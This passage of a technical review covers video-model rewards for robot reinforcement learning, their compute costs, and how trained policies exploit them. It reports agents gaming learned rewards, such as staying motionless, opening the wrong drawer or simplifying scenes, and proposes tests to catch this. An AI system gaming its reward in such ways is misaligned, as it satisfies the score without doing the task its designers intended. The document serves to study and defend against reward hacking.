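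Choosing the method's settings also requires some footage. Luo, Zeng and colleagues compared the rewards for a good and a bad video from each environment, and picked the noise level and other settings that separated the two rewards most clearly. This takes less computation than training agents with every setting and, unlike the original TADPoLe experiments, doesn't tune on the true return. They report that the chosen settings also work with new prompts in the same environment, so one good video of any behaviour may be enough.

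### Demonstrations from a poor agent

Expert videos are hard to collect, so Luo, Zeng and colleagues also trained the small model on videos from an agent that took expert actions 30% of the time and random ones otherwise. They tested this version only in visual planning, in which the robot follows a generated video, as in UniPi.

In visual planning with expert data, both probabilistic versions did better overall than the other methods. With the flawed data, the standard version got worse, but the inverse version's average did not. The small model by itself fell from 23.7% to 20.0%. On Drawer Close, the inverse version rose from 53.3% to 93.3%, more likely because of variation between runs than because random actions helped.

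The result suggests that the small model can contribute information about the robot's appearance and surroundings even when the behaviour in its videos is poor. This should help a reward too, but it may not, because a reward has to rank good and bad attempts, while a planner only has to generate one good video. A small model trained on clumsy movements might make clumsy movements score higher.

*Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025) extends this idea by adding the robot's own experience to the small model's training data, then combining the small model with a large one through inverse probabilistic adaptation. This work is also about planning, so it does not show whether a reward model could improve in the same way. A reward model would carry an extra risk, because an agent that had learned to exploit it would supply the training videos for its next version.

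### Tests with larger models

AnimateDiff is small by current standards. GenReward uses CogVideoX-5B, which has more than three times as many parameters. Wang and colleagues say GenReward is meant to transfer knowledge to unseen tasks. The scene and exact tasks in their main tests were new to the model, but Meta-World's dense reward already defined the goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can define a new goal.

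The main version of TeViR uses no reward from the environment, but its training videos covered every Meta-World task in the tests. Chen, Li and colleagues, who developed it, wrote ten versions of each task description. This should make the model less sensitive to wording, though rewording "close a window" is a much smaller change than switching to a new task. They list training on internet-scale video as future work.

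Vision–language models are an alternative source of reward for new instructions. Mei and colleagues consider them better at generalising, but warn that they can hallucinate, which gives the agent misleading rewards and slows its learning.

### Does the type of video model matter?

Huang and colleagues' comparison of Diffusion Reward with VIPER on unseen tasks doesn't show whether diffusion models generalise better than autoregressive ones, because the two methods differ in both the video model and the reward formula. They did test each change separately, but on Adroit tasks that were in the training videos. VIPER may also have been at a disadvantage because it normally receives a task label, and the training videos had none.

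VIPER's success with a new pairing of robot arm and task isn't enough to answer the question either. No diffusion reward has a published result on the same test, and VIPER used a task label, which Diffusion Reward doesn't use.

The study by Luo, Zeng and colleagues gives a better idea of how much the training data matters. They used only diffusion models and kept the reward formula and the learning algorithm fixed. Average success on Meta-World still ranged from 30% to 68%, depending on the models' training data and how the experimenters combined the models. Differences this large could easily hide an effect of the model type.

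An autoregressive model trained on captioned video could also follow new instructions. It could compute the log-probability of the agent's frames with the prompt and subtract the log-probability without it:

r = ln p(frame | history, prompt) − ln p(frame | history)

TADPoLe's reconstruction term estimates this same difference from a single noise level, but without taking earlier frames into account. Training an autoregressive model and a diffusion model on the same captioned videos, then using each to compute this difference on unseen tasks, would separate the effect of the model type from the effects of the data and the reward formula.

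## What each reward costs to compute

An agent needs a reward at every step, so one training run can call the reward model millions of times. Every 10 milliseconds of reward computation adds 2.8 hours per million steps. The total time depends on how often a method runs its network and how large that network is. Some methods also need days of preparation before the agent starts learning.

### Network passes per step

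| Method | Passes per step | Parameters in that network | Reported hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 1 | About 6 million (Control Suite) or 25 million (Atari) | One V100 or A100 |
| Diffusion Reward | 10 per sampled frame | Small transformer with 16 blocks | One A40 |
| TADPoLe | 2 | 866 million | One V100 |
| Video-TADPoLe | 2, each on a whole window | 1.3 billion | One V100 |
| GenReward | 1 encoder pass every 128 steps | Encoder of a 5-billion-parameter generator | 16 A100s, for fine-tuning |

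The VIPER sizes are estimates from the layer widths listed in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*.

VIPER needs one pass because the transformer receives all the actual codes at once and predicts each from those before it, which is called teacher forcing. Generating a Control Suite frame would take 64 passes, one for each code.

Diffusion Reward's ten denoising steps have to run one after another, although several sampled frames can run in parallel.

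TADPoLe's two predictions don't depend on each other, so they can run as a batch of two. But its denoising network has about 140 times as many parameters as VIPER's Control Suite transformer, so two passes can easily take longer than ten passes through a small network. Luo and colleagues report totals of about 1.3 billion parameters for the image model and 1.5 billion for the video model. These totals include a decoder that the reward never uses and a text encoder that needs to run only once per prompt. At four bytes per parameter, the denoising network alone takes up 3.5 GB of memory for TADPoLe and 5.3 GB for Video-TADPoLe.

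Video-TADPoLe reduces computation by reusing its window scores. In a 300-frame episode with four-frame windows, scoring every frame separately would take nearly 1,200 window evaluations. The episode has only 297 different windows, so reuse reduces this to 297 evaluations, which require 594 predictions, or about two per step. Each prediction covers four frames, so the computation per step still grows with the window length.

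GenReward's generator is the largest network in the table, but it only has to produce one video per task. After that, the program can remove the generator from memory and keep the encoder.

### Measured speeds

Huang and colleagues timed Diffusion Reward on the Adroit Door task with an A40 GPU, using one to four sampled frames per reward. The other two columns are their speeds converted to times.

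| Sampled frames | Frames per second | Milliseconds per frame | Hours for 3 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 55.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 45.9 | 21.8 | 18.2 |

Their text gives 87.7 frames per second for one sample, which would shorten the run by less than ten minutes.

The paper doesn't specify whether these speeds cover the whole training loop or only the reward, and the numbers fit both. Each extra sample adds about 3.4 milliseconds, which would be very fast for ten consecutive passes through 16 transformer blocks. The program probably processes the samples as a batch, so extra samples add little time and the first could account for most of the 11.6 milliseconds. If the first sample also takes only 3.4 milliseconds, the other 8.2 must go to something else, such as the simulator and the policy's training.

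The speeds and the budget may also use different definitions of a frame. On Adroit, the agent repeats each action for two frames. If the speeds are measured in actions and the budget of 3 million is in frames, the run takes half as long as the table suggests.

Wang and colleagues measured complete training runs of 1 million steps on Meta-World's Pick Place. They included RoboCLIP, which uses a pretrained vision–language model to compare the agent's footage with a description or a demonstration.

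| Reward | Training time | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward only | 102 hours | – |
| GenReward | 106 hours | 14 ms |
| Diffusion Reward | 109 hours | 25 ms |
| RoboCLIP | 119 hours | 61 ms |

None of the learned rewards adds much to the training time here, because DreamerV3, the learning algorithm in the main experiments, does a lot of computation of its own. Training with the dense reward alone already takes 367 milliseconds per step. For an algorithm that needs only 10 milliseconds per step, an extra 25 would more than triple the training time. The three-hour gap between GenReward and Diffusion Reward is small enough to come from differences in implementation or in how busy the computer was.

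VIPER's share of the training time follows from a comparison that Escontrela and colleagues made with MaskGIT, the model that needs up to eight passes per frame. MaskGIT made the reward about 8 times slower to compute and training 2.5 times slower overall. If the reward takes a fraction f of the training time with VIPER's usual model, then

(1 − f) + 8f = 2.5

which gives f = 0.21. A 10-hour run would therefore spend about 2 hours on rewards. A diffusion model that needed ten passes of the same cost would extend the run to about 29 hours. Diffusion Reward's passes are probably cheaper than that, because its network processes a single new frame and two past ones, while VIPER's transformer processes up to 16 frames.

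### A budget for one experiment

At the published A40 speeds, five Adroit runs with Diffusion Reward take about 48 GPU-hours with one sample per reward and 91 with four. The 40 runs needed to detect a 20-point difference on an all-or-nothing task would take 386 GPU-hours with one sample, or 16 days on a single GPU. These figures are too low if the published speeds exclude time spent on simulation and policy training.

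TADPoLe makes two noise predictions per step, so a run of 2 million steps on the Humanoid or Dog needs 4 million predictions, and a Meta-World run of 700,000 steps needs 1.4 million. Luo and colleagues trained on a single V100, but their paper gives no running time. If each pair of predictions took 50 milliseconds, the rewards for 2 million steps would take 28 hours, so it's worth timing a few hundred rewards before starting a long run.

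### Costs before training starts

VIPER's expert videos for the Control Suite and Atari took a lot of compute to produce, because they came from agents trained on the true reward. Escontrela and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes per task and kept the best 50 for the Control Suite and the best 100 for Atari. Researchers who already have suitable videos can skip this step, but those who create them this way need a full reinforcement learning run before they can learn a reward from the videos.

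Training the video model took 500,000 updates of 32 clips each, on hardware roughly equivalent to four V100s. One model covers all 15 Control Suite tasks, so it does not have to be retrained for each one.

Diffusion Reward needs much less training than VIPER. Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model for 100 passes through the videos, in batches of four examples. If each of the 5,039 Meta-World frames counts as one example, that is about 126,000 updates and 500,000 examples, compared with 16 million clips for VIPER. The scripted controller that made the Meta-World videos also takes almost no compute to run.

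TADPoLe has no preparation cost for the user apart from choosing the noise level and weights, because other groups paid for the pretraining.

Fine-tuning GenReward's generator took seven days on 16 A100s, or 2,688 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues don't include this in their training times. Each GenReward run is three hours shorter than a Diffusion Reward run, so if each run uses one GPU, it would take about 900 runs to save as many GPU-hours as the fine-tuning used. They skipped the fine-tuning in their Control Suite tests.

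### Ways to reduce the cost

**Fewer codes.** Encoding each frame as an 8 × 8 grid instead of 16 × 16 cuts the number of codes by three quarters, from 4,096 to 1,024 for a window of 16 frames. Attention compares codes in pairs, so that part of the computation falls by a factor of 16. But a coarser grid can lose small objects. Escontrela and colleagues found that it can miss the ball in the Atari game Breakout. When that happens, the reward can't be used to train an agent to hit the ball. For RLBench they used the finer grid but shortened the window to four frames, which also gives 1,024 codes but loses some information about movement.

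Cutting Diffusion Reward's denoising steps from ten to five would halve its denoising computation but make the entropy estimate cruder, and agents did best with about ten steps. TADPoLe can't reduce its computation this way because it never runs a full denoising sequence.

**Batching.** A GPU can score frames more efficiently in batches than one at a time. Escontrela and colleagues batched frames from several environments and report only a small decrease in training speed. Another option is to score all of an episode's frames together once it ends. This suits Video-TADPoLe, which needs later frames anyway, but the agent can't learn from an episode until its rewards are ready. Large batches also need more memory.

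**Storing rewards.** The algorithms in these experiments keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. In Huang and colleagues' settings, the agent draws 256 stored steps for every two new ones, so it uses each step about 128 times on average. Storing the reward avoids recomputing it at each use. However, an unlucky noise sample then affects that step's reward for as long as the step remains in the buffer. A stored RND bonus also becomes outdated as the agent explores. Storing the bonus separately from the diffusion reward would let the program update the bonus, which takes little compute, without running the diffusion model again.

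GenReward computes its reward only once every 128 steps, or about 7,800 times in a million steps. If these computations took up all of its four extra hours, each would take 1.8 seconds, and scoring every step would add 512 hours. Scoring so rarely gives the agent little information about which of the 128 steps earned the reward. For a reward that scores individual frames, one could instead score a random quarter of the steps and multiply those rewards by four. This leaves the expected total unchanged but makes the reward noisier, which matters most for methods that already use a single noise sample.

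**Distilling the reward.** A small network can learn to predict the video model's reward from a frame. Labelling 200,000 frames with TADPoLe takes 400,000 predictions, a tenth of what a full run needs, and the small network could score the rest. It would also smooth out some of the noise, since it learns the average reward for similar frames. But it is only reliable for footage like its training examples, and an improving agent keeps producing new footage. The video model would therefore have to label fresh frames throughout training, including those the small network scores unusually high.

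TD-MPC, the learning algorithm that TADPoLe uses, predicts rewards when it plans. With the Humanoid settings, it considers 512 action sequences of up to five steps and refines them 12 times, which comes to about 30,000 predicted rewards per action. Running a diffusion model for each prediction would be impractical.

### Whether faster video generators help

Video generation has become much faster. In *Reward Forcing*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) converted Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, into a generator that needs only four denoising steps. The "reward" in the title is a score for the quality of motion in generated videos. The converted model produces 23.1 frames per second on an H100 GPU, compared with 0.78 for the original. Its overall score on a video quality benchmark is almost the same, at 84.13 compared with 84.26. The main stage of the conversion took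 three hours on 64 H200 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Other converted models of the same size produce 17 to 21 frames per second.

Little of this thirtyfold speedup applies to scoring existing video, because TADPoLe makes only two predictions at one noise level, and a four-step model of the same size takes about as long per prediction as the original. The conversion may also make the score less reliable. Lu and colleagues train the network so that its finished videos resemble those of the original model, and it can do this well without accurately predicting the noise in an agent's footage.

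Diffusion Reward could gain more, because it does generate frames. Reducing ten steps to four would make it about 2.5 times as fast if denoising takes all of the 11.6 milliseconds per frame, but only 1.2 times as fast if denoising takes 3.4 milliseconds. However, the converted model may generate less varied videos, because the conversion minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new model to the original, which penalises generating implausible videos more heavily than omitting plausible ones. A model that has lost some plausible continuations will appear too certain about the next frame, and the entropy reward will be too high. Lu and colleagues also report that videos from such models tend to become more static as the conversion proceeds, which they counteract by favouring examples with more movement. This tendency could also distort the reward, which depends on how varied the predictions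 are.

The converted model is faster partly because each frame depends only on those before it, so the model can store its intermediate results and process just the new frames. A reward could use this too. Video-TADPoLe currently reprocesses each frame in every window that contains it. A model of this kind could avoid most of that repetition, but its score for a frame could no longer take later frames into account.

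For GenReward, a faster generator saves almost no time if each task needs only one video. An 80-frame clip takes 103 seconds with the original model and 3.5 seconds with the fast one at the speeds above, while training the agent takes 106 hours. Speed would matter if the agent received a new goal video in every episode, so that its reward no longer depended on imitating one particular solution. A million training steps is about 3,900 episodes of 256 steps, and generating a video for each episode would take 111 hours with the original model and less than four with the fast one.

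## How policies exploit these rewards, and how to catch it

An agent that collects millions of scores from a video model is also searching for the model's mistakes. When the model scores frames too high, the agent gets extra reward, and training makes the behaviour that produced those frames more frequent. This can lead to reward exploitation, in which the agent raises the learned reward without doing the intended task.

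Tests on recorded videos easily miss these mistakes. Suppose each behaviour's score is its real merit plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error averages about 1.9 among 20 recorded videos, but about 4.9 among a million behaviours that an agent might try. Because the agent seeks high scores, it tends to favour behaviours with large positive errors. The errors may also grow, because recorded videos usually show experts or random movement, while a half-trained agent moves in ways that resemble neither.

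An agent can only exploit errors that recur. TADPoLe and Diffusion Reward draw new noise for every score, so a sample that happens to inflate the reward does so only once, although the inflated value stays in the replay buffer. But if the network scores a frame too high whenever the gripper covers the mug, the agent can get the extra reward repeatedly by returning to that position.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model of the environment as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. Its main theorem shows that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, and the matching result for rewards follows as a special case. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular training run will reach one of the wrongly ranked policies, so that has to be checked by experiment.

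Video models that generate the agent's experience have the same weakness. In *WoVR* (2026), errors build up over long generated episodes until a failed attempt appears to succeed, which pushes the policy towards imaginary successes. *WoVR* therefore starts some episodes near the decisive moments, so that the model has less to predict. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate model to score how hallucinated the generated footage is, and uses that score during policy training.

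VIPER and TADPoLe avoid this problem because they score real simulator footage, but their learning algorithms may reintroduce it. DreamerV3, for example, trains its policy on imagined trajectories with predicted rewards, so the policy can exploit errors in those predictions. Experimenters should therefore log both the video model's reward on real frames and the reward DreamerV3 predicts.

### When success and exploitation rise together

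The most detailed recent evidence comes from vision–language reward models. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind TADPoLe) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight frames whether the robot has followed an instruction. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

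| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a similar model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer would have passed two common checks. The success rate rose during training, and before training Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, so the 85% mostly reflects how easily Robometer distinguishes clumsy attempts from successes.

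Training can increase a failure even if it scores below success. When training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, the ideal result multiplies the share of each outcome by exp(r/κ), where r is the reward and κ the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. With invented scores and κ = 0.5, this gives:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Share after |
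|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.60 | 30.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.58 | 24.1% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 45.5% |

Both high-scoring outcomes become more frequent as they replace the clumsy failures. Luo, Xu and colleagues generalized this into the rule that an outcome becomes more frequent if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace. On a second task, stacking a cube, they used the rule to predict in which of three arrangements training would increase wrong-object stacks. These rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

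The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Over 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

To fix this, they rendered each attempt again with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then doesn't show in the picture and earns no reward. Anyone training in a simulator could do the same before computing a diffusion reward. The fix wouldn't help when the robot handles the right object incorrectly.

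These rewards are not diffusion scores, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the argument about competing outcomes applies to any reward, and Diffusion Reward has no task description to distinguish one drawer from another.

### Failures in published agents

*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* describes the clearest case of policies exploiting a video-model reward. On RLBench, VIPER's video model assigned high likelihoods to a motionless arm, and the resulting policies rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations caused this, because the arm accelerates slowly in them and the simulator records so many frames that neighbouring ones look almost identical. So they kept only every fourth frame, both for training the video model and for computing the reward.

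Using only every fourth frame can remove the agent's incentive to stay still. Suppose 60% of neighbouring frame pairs in the demonstrations show no visible change, and the rest show one predictable movement. The agent then earns more by staying still (ln 0.6 = −0.51) than by moving (ln 0.4 = −0.92). With every fourth frame, the scene must stay still for four intervals to show no change. If the intervals are independent, the probability of this is 0.6⁴ = 0.13, so staying still earns −2.04 and moving earns −0.14. Long pauses in the demonstrations would bring the problem back.

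In the Atari game Pong, the scoreboard disrupted the reward. The expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every training video. Once the opponent scored, the agent's frames contained a digit that had never appeared there in the training videos, and play became more erratic. Policies were generally more stable when Escontrela and colleagues masked the scoreboard before training the video model. The agent gained nothing from playing erratically, so this isn't strictly exploitation, but it shows how an irrelevant detail can disturb a reward based on the whole frame.

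Agents also tended to stay still under a reward that doesn't use probabilities. Escontrela and colleagues tried rewarding agents when the real features of upcoming frames were close to those a network had predicted. The agents often ended up holding a high-scoring pose, much as the ViCLIP-trained dog did.

TADPoLe could have a similar problem. Luo and colleagues warn that for some prompts the agent may stay still because its appearance already matches the noun, but they don't measure how often this happens. Suppose that for the prompt "a person walking", a standing humanoid earns 0.6 per step, a walking one earns 0.7 and a fallen one earns nothing. Standing for a 300-step episode earns 180. An agent that walks until it falls has to stay up for at least 258 steps to earn more, so early attempts at walking lower its return.

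It is harder to tell whether the Diffusion Reward policy that carried a puck away from its target was exploiting its reward or was just badly trained. Carrying the puck smoothly in the wrong direction may have earned a high entropy-based reward, but Wang and colleagues show the behaviour only in still images from the Bin Picking task, without the learned reward at each step. Scoring that episode and a successful one with the same video model would show which explanation is right.

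### Likelihood and simple images

An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a higher likelihood means a shorter description. Simple pictures take few bits, so a model can give them a higher likelihood than the detailed pictures it was trained on. Escontrela and colleagues cite the example of models trained on handwritten digits, for which the most likely image is often an empty background, although every training image contains a digit.

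Several kinds of generative model have this bias. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) tested DenseFlow, which computes exact likelihoods. DenseFlow assigned very high likelihoods to sketches and other renditions that were poorly represented in its training data. It also scored a set of unusual generated images above highly photorealistic ones. The paper concludes that this bias is fundamental to likelihood scores.

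*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) is the closest thing to an adversarial test of a diffusion model's likelihood, because it searches for images to which the model assigns a high probability instead of sampling typical ones. It found blurry and cartoon-like images, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Latent diffusion models, which work on compressed images as most video models do, behaved similarly. The likely reason is the amount of information in each image, based on a comparison with its size as a compressed PNG file.

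Both papers study still images, and the search could change the picture freely. A robot has less control over what its camera sees, but it can push an object out of view. Suppose VIPER's encoder divides each frame into 64 codes. With a mug in view, 60 background codes have probability 0.99 and four mug codes have probability 0.5, so the reward is −3.4 per step. Without the mug, all 64 codes have probability 0.99 and the reward rises to −0.6.

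Knocking the mug off the table produces one surprising frame. If the probability of each of the mug's four codes drops to 0.001, the reward for that step is −28.2, which is 24.9 below normal. The agent gains 2.7 on every later step, so it recovers the loss within ten steps. This exploit works only if the model assigns high probability to the empty table staying empty. If an empty table is so unfamiliar that the model becomes less certain about every code, the agent loses reward instead.

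Stillness is the better-documented version of this problem in video. The motionless arm is one example. Another comes from tests by Li and colleagues, in which duplicating frames raised VIPER's reward.

A possible remedy is to subtract from the reward the log-likelihood under a second video model, trained on varied but aimless movement. Anything that makes a frame easy for both models to predict would then largely cancel out. But the second model must also be reliable on the agent's frames, or the agent can exploit the difference between the two models' errors.

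### Predictable histories and prompt effects

The entropy reward depends only on the last two frames, so the agent scores well whenever what follows them is predictable, including when it holds a familiar pose or moves smoothly in the wrong direction.

The model's short history also lets an agent collect reward by repeating the same movement. Suppose reaching for a mug takes 20 steps and scores well because the expert videos always show it. An agent could reach for the mug, pull back and reach again, and each reach would earn as much as the first because the model has no record of the earlier ones. Pulling back may reduce the reward if the experts never do it, but finishing the task could reduce it more if the model predicts the mug's movement poorly. No published experiment has tested for this behaviour.

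The reward can be high even when the diffusion model's prediction of the continuation is wrong, as long as the prediction is confident. Huang and colleagues tested the reward on recorded videos and found that it ranks behaviour imperfectly, but they did not show that an agent learned to exploit this.

TADPoLe's weak point is its emphasis on the gap between two noise predictions. The good frame in the earlier example earned 0.77. A frame where the prompt changes the prediction more but makes it worse, with an alignment term of 0.001 and a reconstruction term of −0.001, earns

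ln(1 + 2) − ln(1 + 0.2) = 1.10 − 0.18 = 0.92

The agent would therefore get more reward for the worse frame. A simple safeguard would be to include the alignment term only when the reconstruction term, averaged over several noise samples, is positive. No published work has tested this change, and it might remove useful reward early in training.

The table separates what researchers have observed from what follows only from the formulas.

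| Reward | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (VIPER) | High scores and passive policies for a motionless arm | Removing objects to simplify the scene |
| Entropy (Diffusion Reward) | Imperfect ranking of flawed videos; one policy that moved a puck the wrong way | Holding familiar poses or repeating an approach |
| Prompt (TADPoLe) | Lower average success than with the success signal alone | Standing still to match a noun; seeking a wide gap between predictions |
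| Goal video (GenReward) | Gains even from goal videos with teleporting objects | High similarity from a matching background without any progress |

No one appears to have published a comparison of how much agents exploit diffusion and autoregressive video rewards. Huang and colleagues came closest by pairing both kinds of model with both entropy and likelihood, but they measured success and the scores of recorded videos rather than exploitation. A direct test would keep the reward formula fixed, train agents on each model's reward, and compare how far the learned return rises without a matching rise in true return.

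### Tests before training

A few hours of scoring can reveal many of these problems before a long training run. The tests need about 20 good attempts at the task, from a scripted controller or a person operating the robot. They should compare episodes of equal length using only the video model's reward, averaged over several noise samples.

The pass criteria below are practical starting points, and a user with more at stake may want stricter ones.

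| Test | Procedure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen frames | Repeat one frame of a good video until the end of the episode. Use the first, middle and highest-scoring frames. | The full video scores higher in at least 19 of 20 cases for each choice of frame. |
| Random-action ladder | Replace 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a good policy's actions with random ones. | The average score drops at every level, each time by more than two standard errors. |
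| Skilled failures | Record smooth attempts that use the wrong object, carry the right one away or stop just before the end. | They score below successes and below the average attempt of a partly trained policy. |
| Changed backgrounds | Render the same movements with different lighting, textures and camera angles. | Good attempts outscore those with 25% random actions in every setting. |
| Wrong prompts | Score videos of two opposite tasks with both prompts. | Each prompt gives the higher score to its own video in at least 19 of 20 pairs. |
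| Hidden camera | Film the 20 highest-scoring episodes from an angle that the reward model doesn't receive. | At least 19 show real progress. |

The frozen-frame test needs an exception for poses. If the task is to kneel, an agent that kneels and stays there has done what the user wanted, so the test should count only the frames before the final pose.

Random-action ladders produce clumsy failures, which are easy to recognise. Robometer would probably have passed such a test and still rewarded the wrong drawer, so skilled failures are the more important test. The comparison with a partly trained policy comes from the rule in *CriticHack*. An early checkpoint that sometimes reaches the object is a better reference than an untrained policy, because almost any purposeful movement outscores an untrained policy's aimless movement.

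A background change that shifts all scores equally does little harm in episodes of equal length. Changes that the agent can cause, such as casting a shadow over the table or blocking the camera with its arm, are more dangerous and should have their own test clips.

For the prompt test, an experimenter has to compare the two videos under both prompts. Suppose TADPoLe gives these average scores:

| Video | "opening a door" | "closing a door" |
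|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Door closes | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The opening video correctly scores higher with the opening prompt (first column), but it also scores higher with the closing prompt, and by a wider margin. Its advantage therefore comes from something unrelated to the instruction. Scoring the videos with only the noun ("a door") as the prompt shows how much of the score comes from the object's presence.

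Another check is to reword the prompt in five ways and see whether the reward still ranks good and bad attempts in the same order, as it should. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that vision–language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same robot footage when only the wording of the instruction changes. TADPoLe uses a different kind of model, but its reward also depends on a text encoder, so it may have the same problem.

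The hidden camera catches errors that come from a limited view. For example, a gripper between the reward camera and a block may look as if it is holding the block. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong vision–language models often fail when part of the scene is out of sight, and that policies learn to exploit the resulting mistakes. The hidden camera must not be used to compute the reward, because an agent can learn to look successful from any view it trains on.

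### Tests during training, with TADPoLe as an example

A reward that passes every test on recorded videos can still produce a bad policy, so the experimenter also needs to compare the learned return with the true return during training. Schroeder and colleagues similarly compare perceived and true success. A high learned return with a low true return indicates exploitation, while low values on both suggest that the reward gives too little guidance. A low learned return with a high true return would mean that the reward scores a valid solution too low.

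Luo and colleagues compare the learned and true returns for Video-TADPoLe. For each walking task, they plot both returns during training and the true return in separate evaluation episodes, with the spread over five runs. They report that the two returns are positively correlated over all training episodes for the Humanoid, and they take this as support for the reward. The Dog's curves are another example.

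The positive correlation is evidence against the worst outcome, in which the learned return climbs while the true return stays near zero. But both agents ended far below those trained on the true reward, so a policy can still walk poorly when the two returns are correlated.

It is also compatible with exploitation late in training. Both returns usually start low and rise as the agent learns to stand, and that shared rise can account for most of the correlation. The following numbers are invented.

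| Training steps | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 60 | 5 |
| 0.6 million | 90 | 40 |
| 0.9 million | 120 | 100 |
| 1.2 million | 140 | 150 |
| 1.5 million | 150 | 140 |
| 1.8 million | 160 | 120 |

The correlation between learned reward and walking performance is 0.94 over all six checkpoints but −0.98 over the last three, because the agent keeps gaining learned reward while its walking gets worse. Someone who looked only at the overall correlation would keep training past the best policy, which came at 1.2 million steps.

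A sensible first criterion is that the true return never falls more than two standard errors below its earlier peak while the learned return is still rising. This should hold in each run separately, because an average over five runs can rise even if the policy in one of them is exploiting the reward, and the Humanoid's final scores varied widely between runs.

Comparing the runs at the same point in training also removes the trend they share. At the end of training, the run with the highest learned return should be among the best by true return. If one run reaches a true return of 190 and another only 100, yet both have a learned return of about 160, the reward doesn't separate a good walker from a mediocre one. Five runs are few for a correlation, so it helps to repeat the comparison at several checkpoints and check whether the pattern is consistent.

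The most informative addition would be to use Video-TADPoLe to score videos of the agents trained on the true reward. This would help explain why the agents trained on Video-TADPoLe's reward fell short.

- If the reference agent has a higher learned return, the reward ranks the two policies correctly. The Video-TADPoLe agent has failed to find the better behaviour, and more exploration or longer training may help.
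- If the Video-TADPoLe agent has the higher learned return, the reward prefers the worse walker. Further training on the same reward is likely to make matters worse.

The published plots show only agents trained with Video-TADPoLe, so we can't tell from them which of these explanations is right. Anyone who still has the trained policies could make the comparison without new training. Scoring 20 episodes of 300 steps, at two noise predictions per frame, takes about 12,000 predictions, compared with 4 million for a training run.

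Many behaviours people would want TADPoLe for, such as kneeling, have no true reward. For these, a person can judge 20 episodes from each of ten checkpoints, or 200 short clips in total. The clips should come from the hidden camera, in random order and without their learned scores, so that the judge can't guess which ones scored highly. Half of each batch should be ordinary episodes and half the highest-scoring ones, because exploitation tends to appear there first.

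When a run fails, the remedy depends on what the high-scoring clips show. Masking helps when they show an irrelevant display, wider frame spacing helps when they show a motionless arm, and re-rendering helps when they show the wrong object. A success signal limits the damage only if it is weighted heavily enough to outweigh the exploit. Some reward models can also learn from failed attempts added to their training data. Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 on deliberately spoiled and partly reversed robot videos, and it taught robots 24 of 40 unseen tasks, while the strong baselines managed fewer than 10. VIPER and Diffusion Reward can't simply add such videos to their training sets, because their models would learn to predict the failures and reward them. They would need a label that separates good attempts from bad ones, or a second model trained only on failures.
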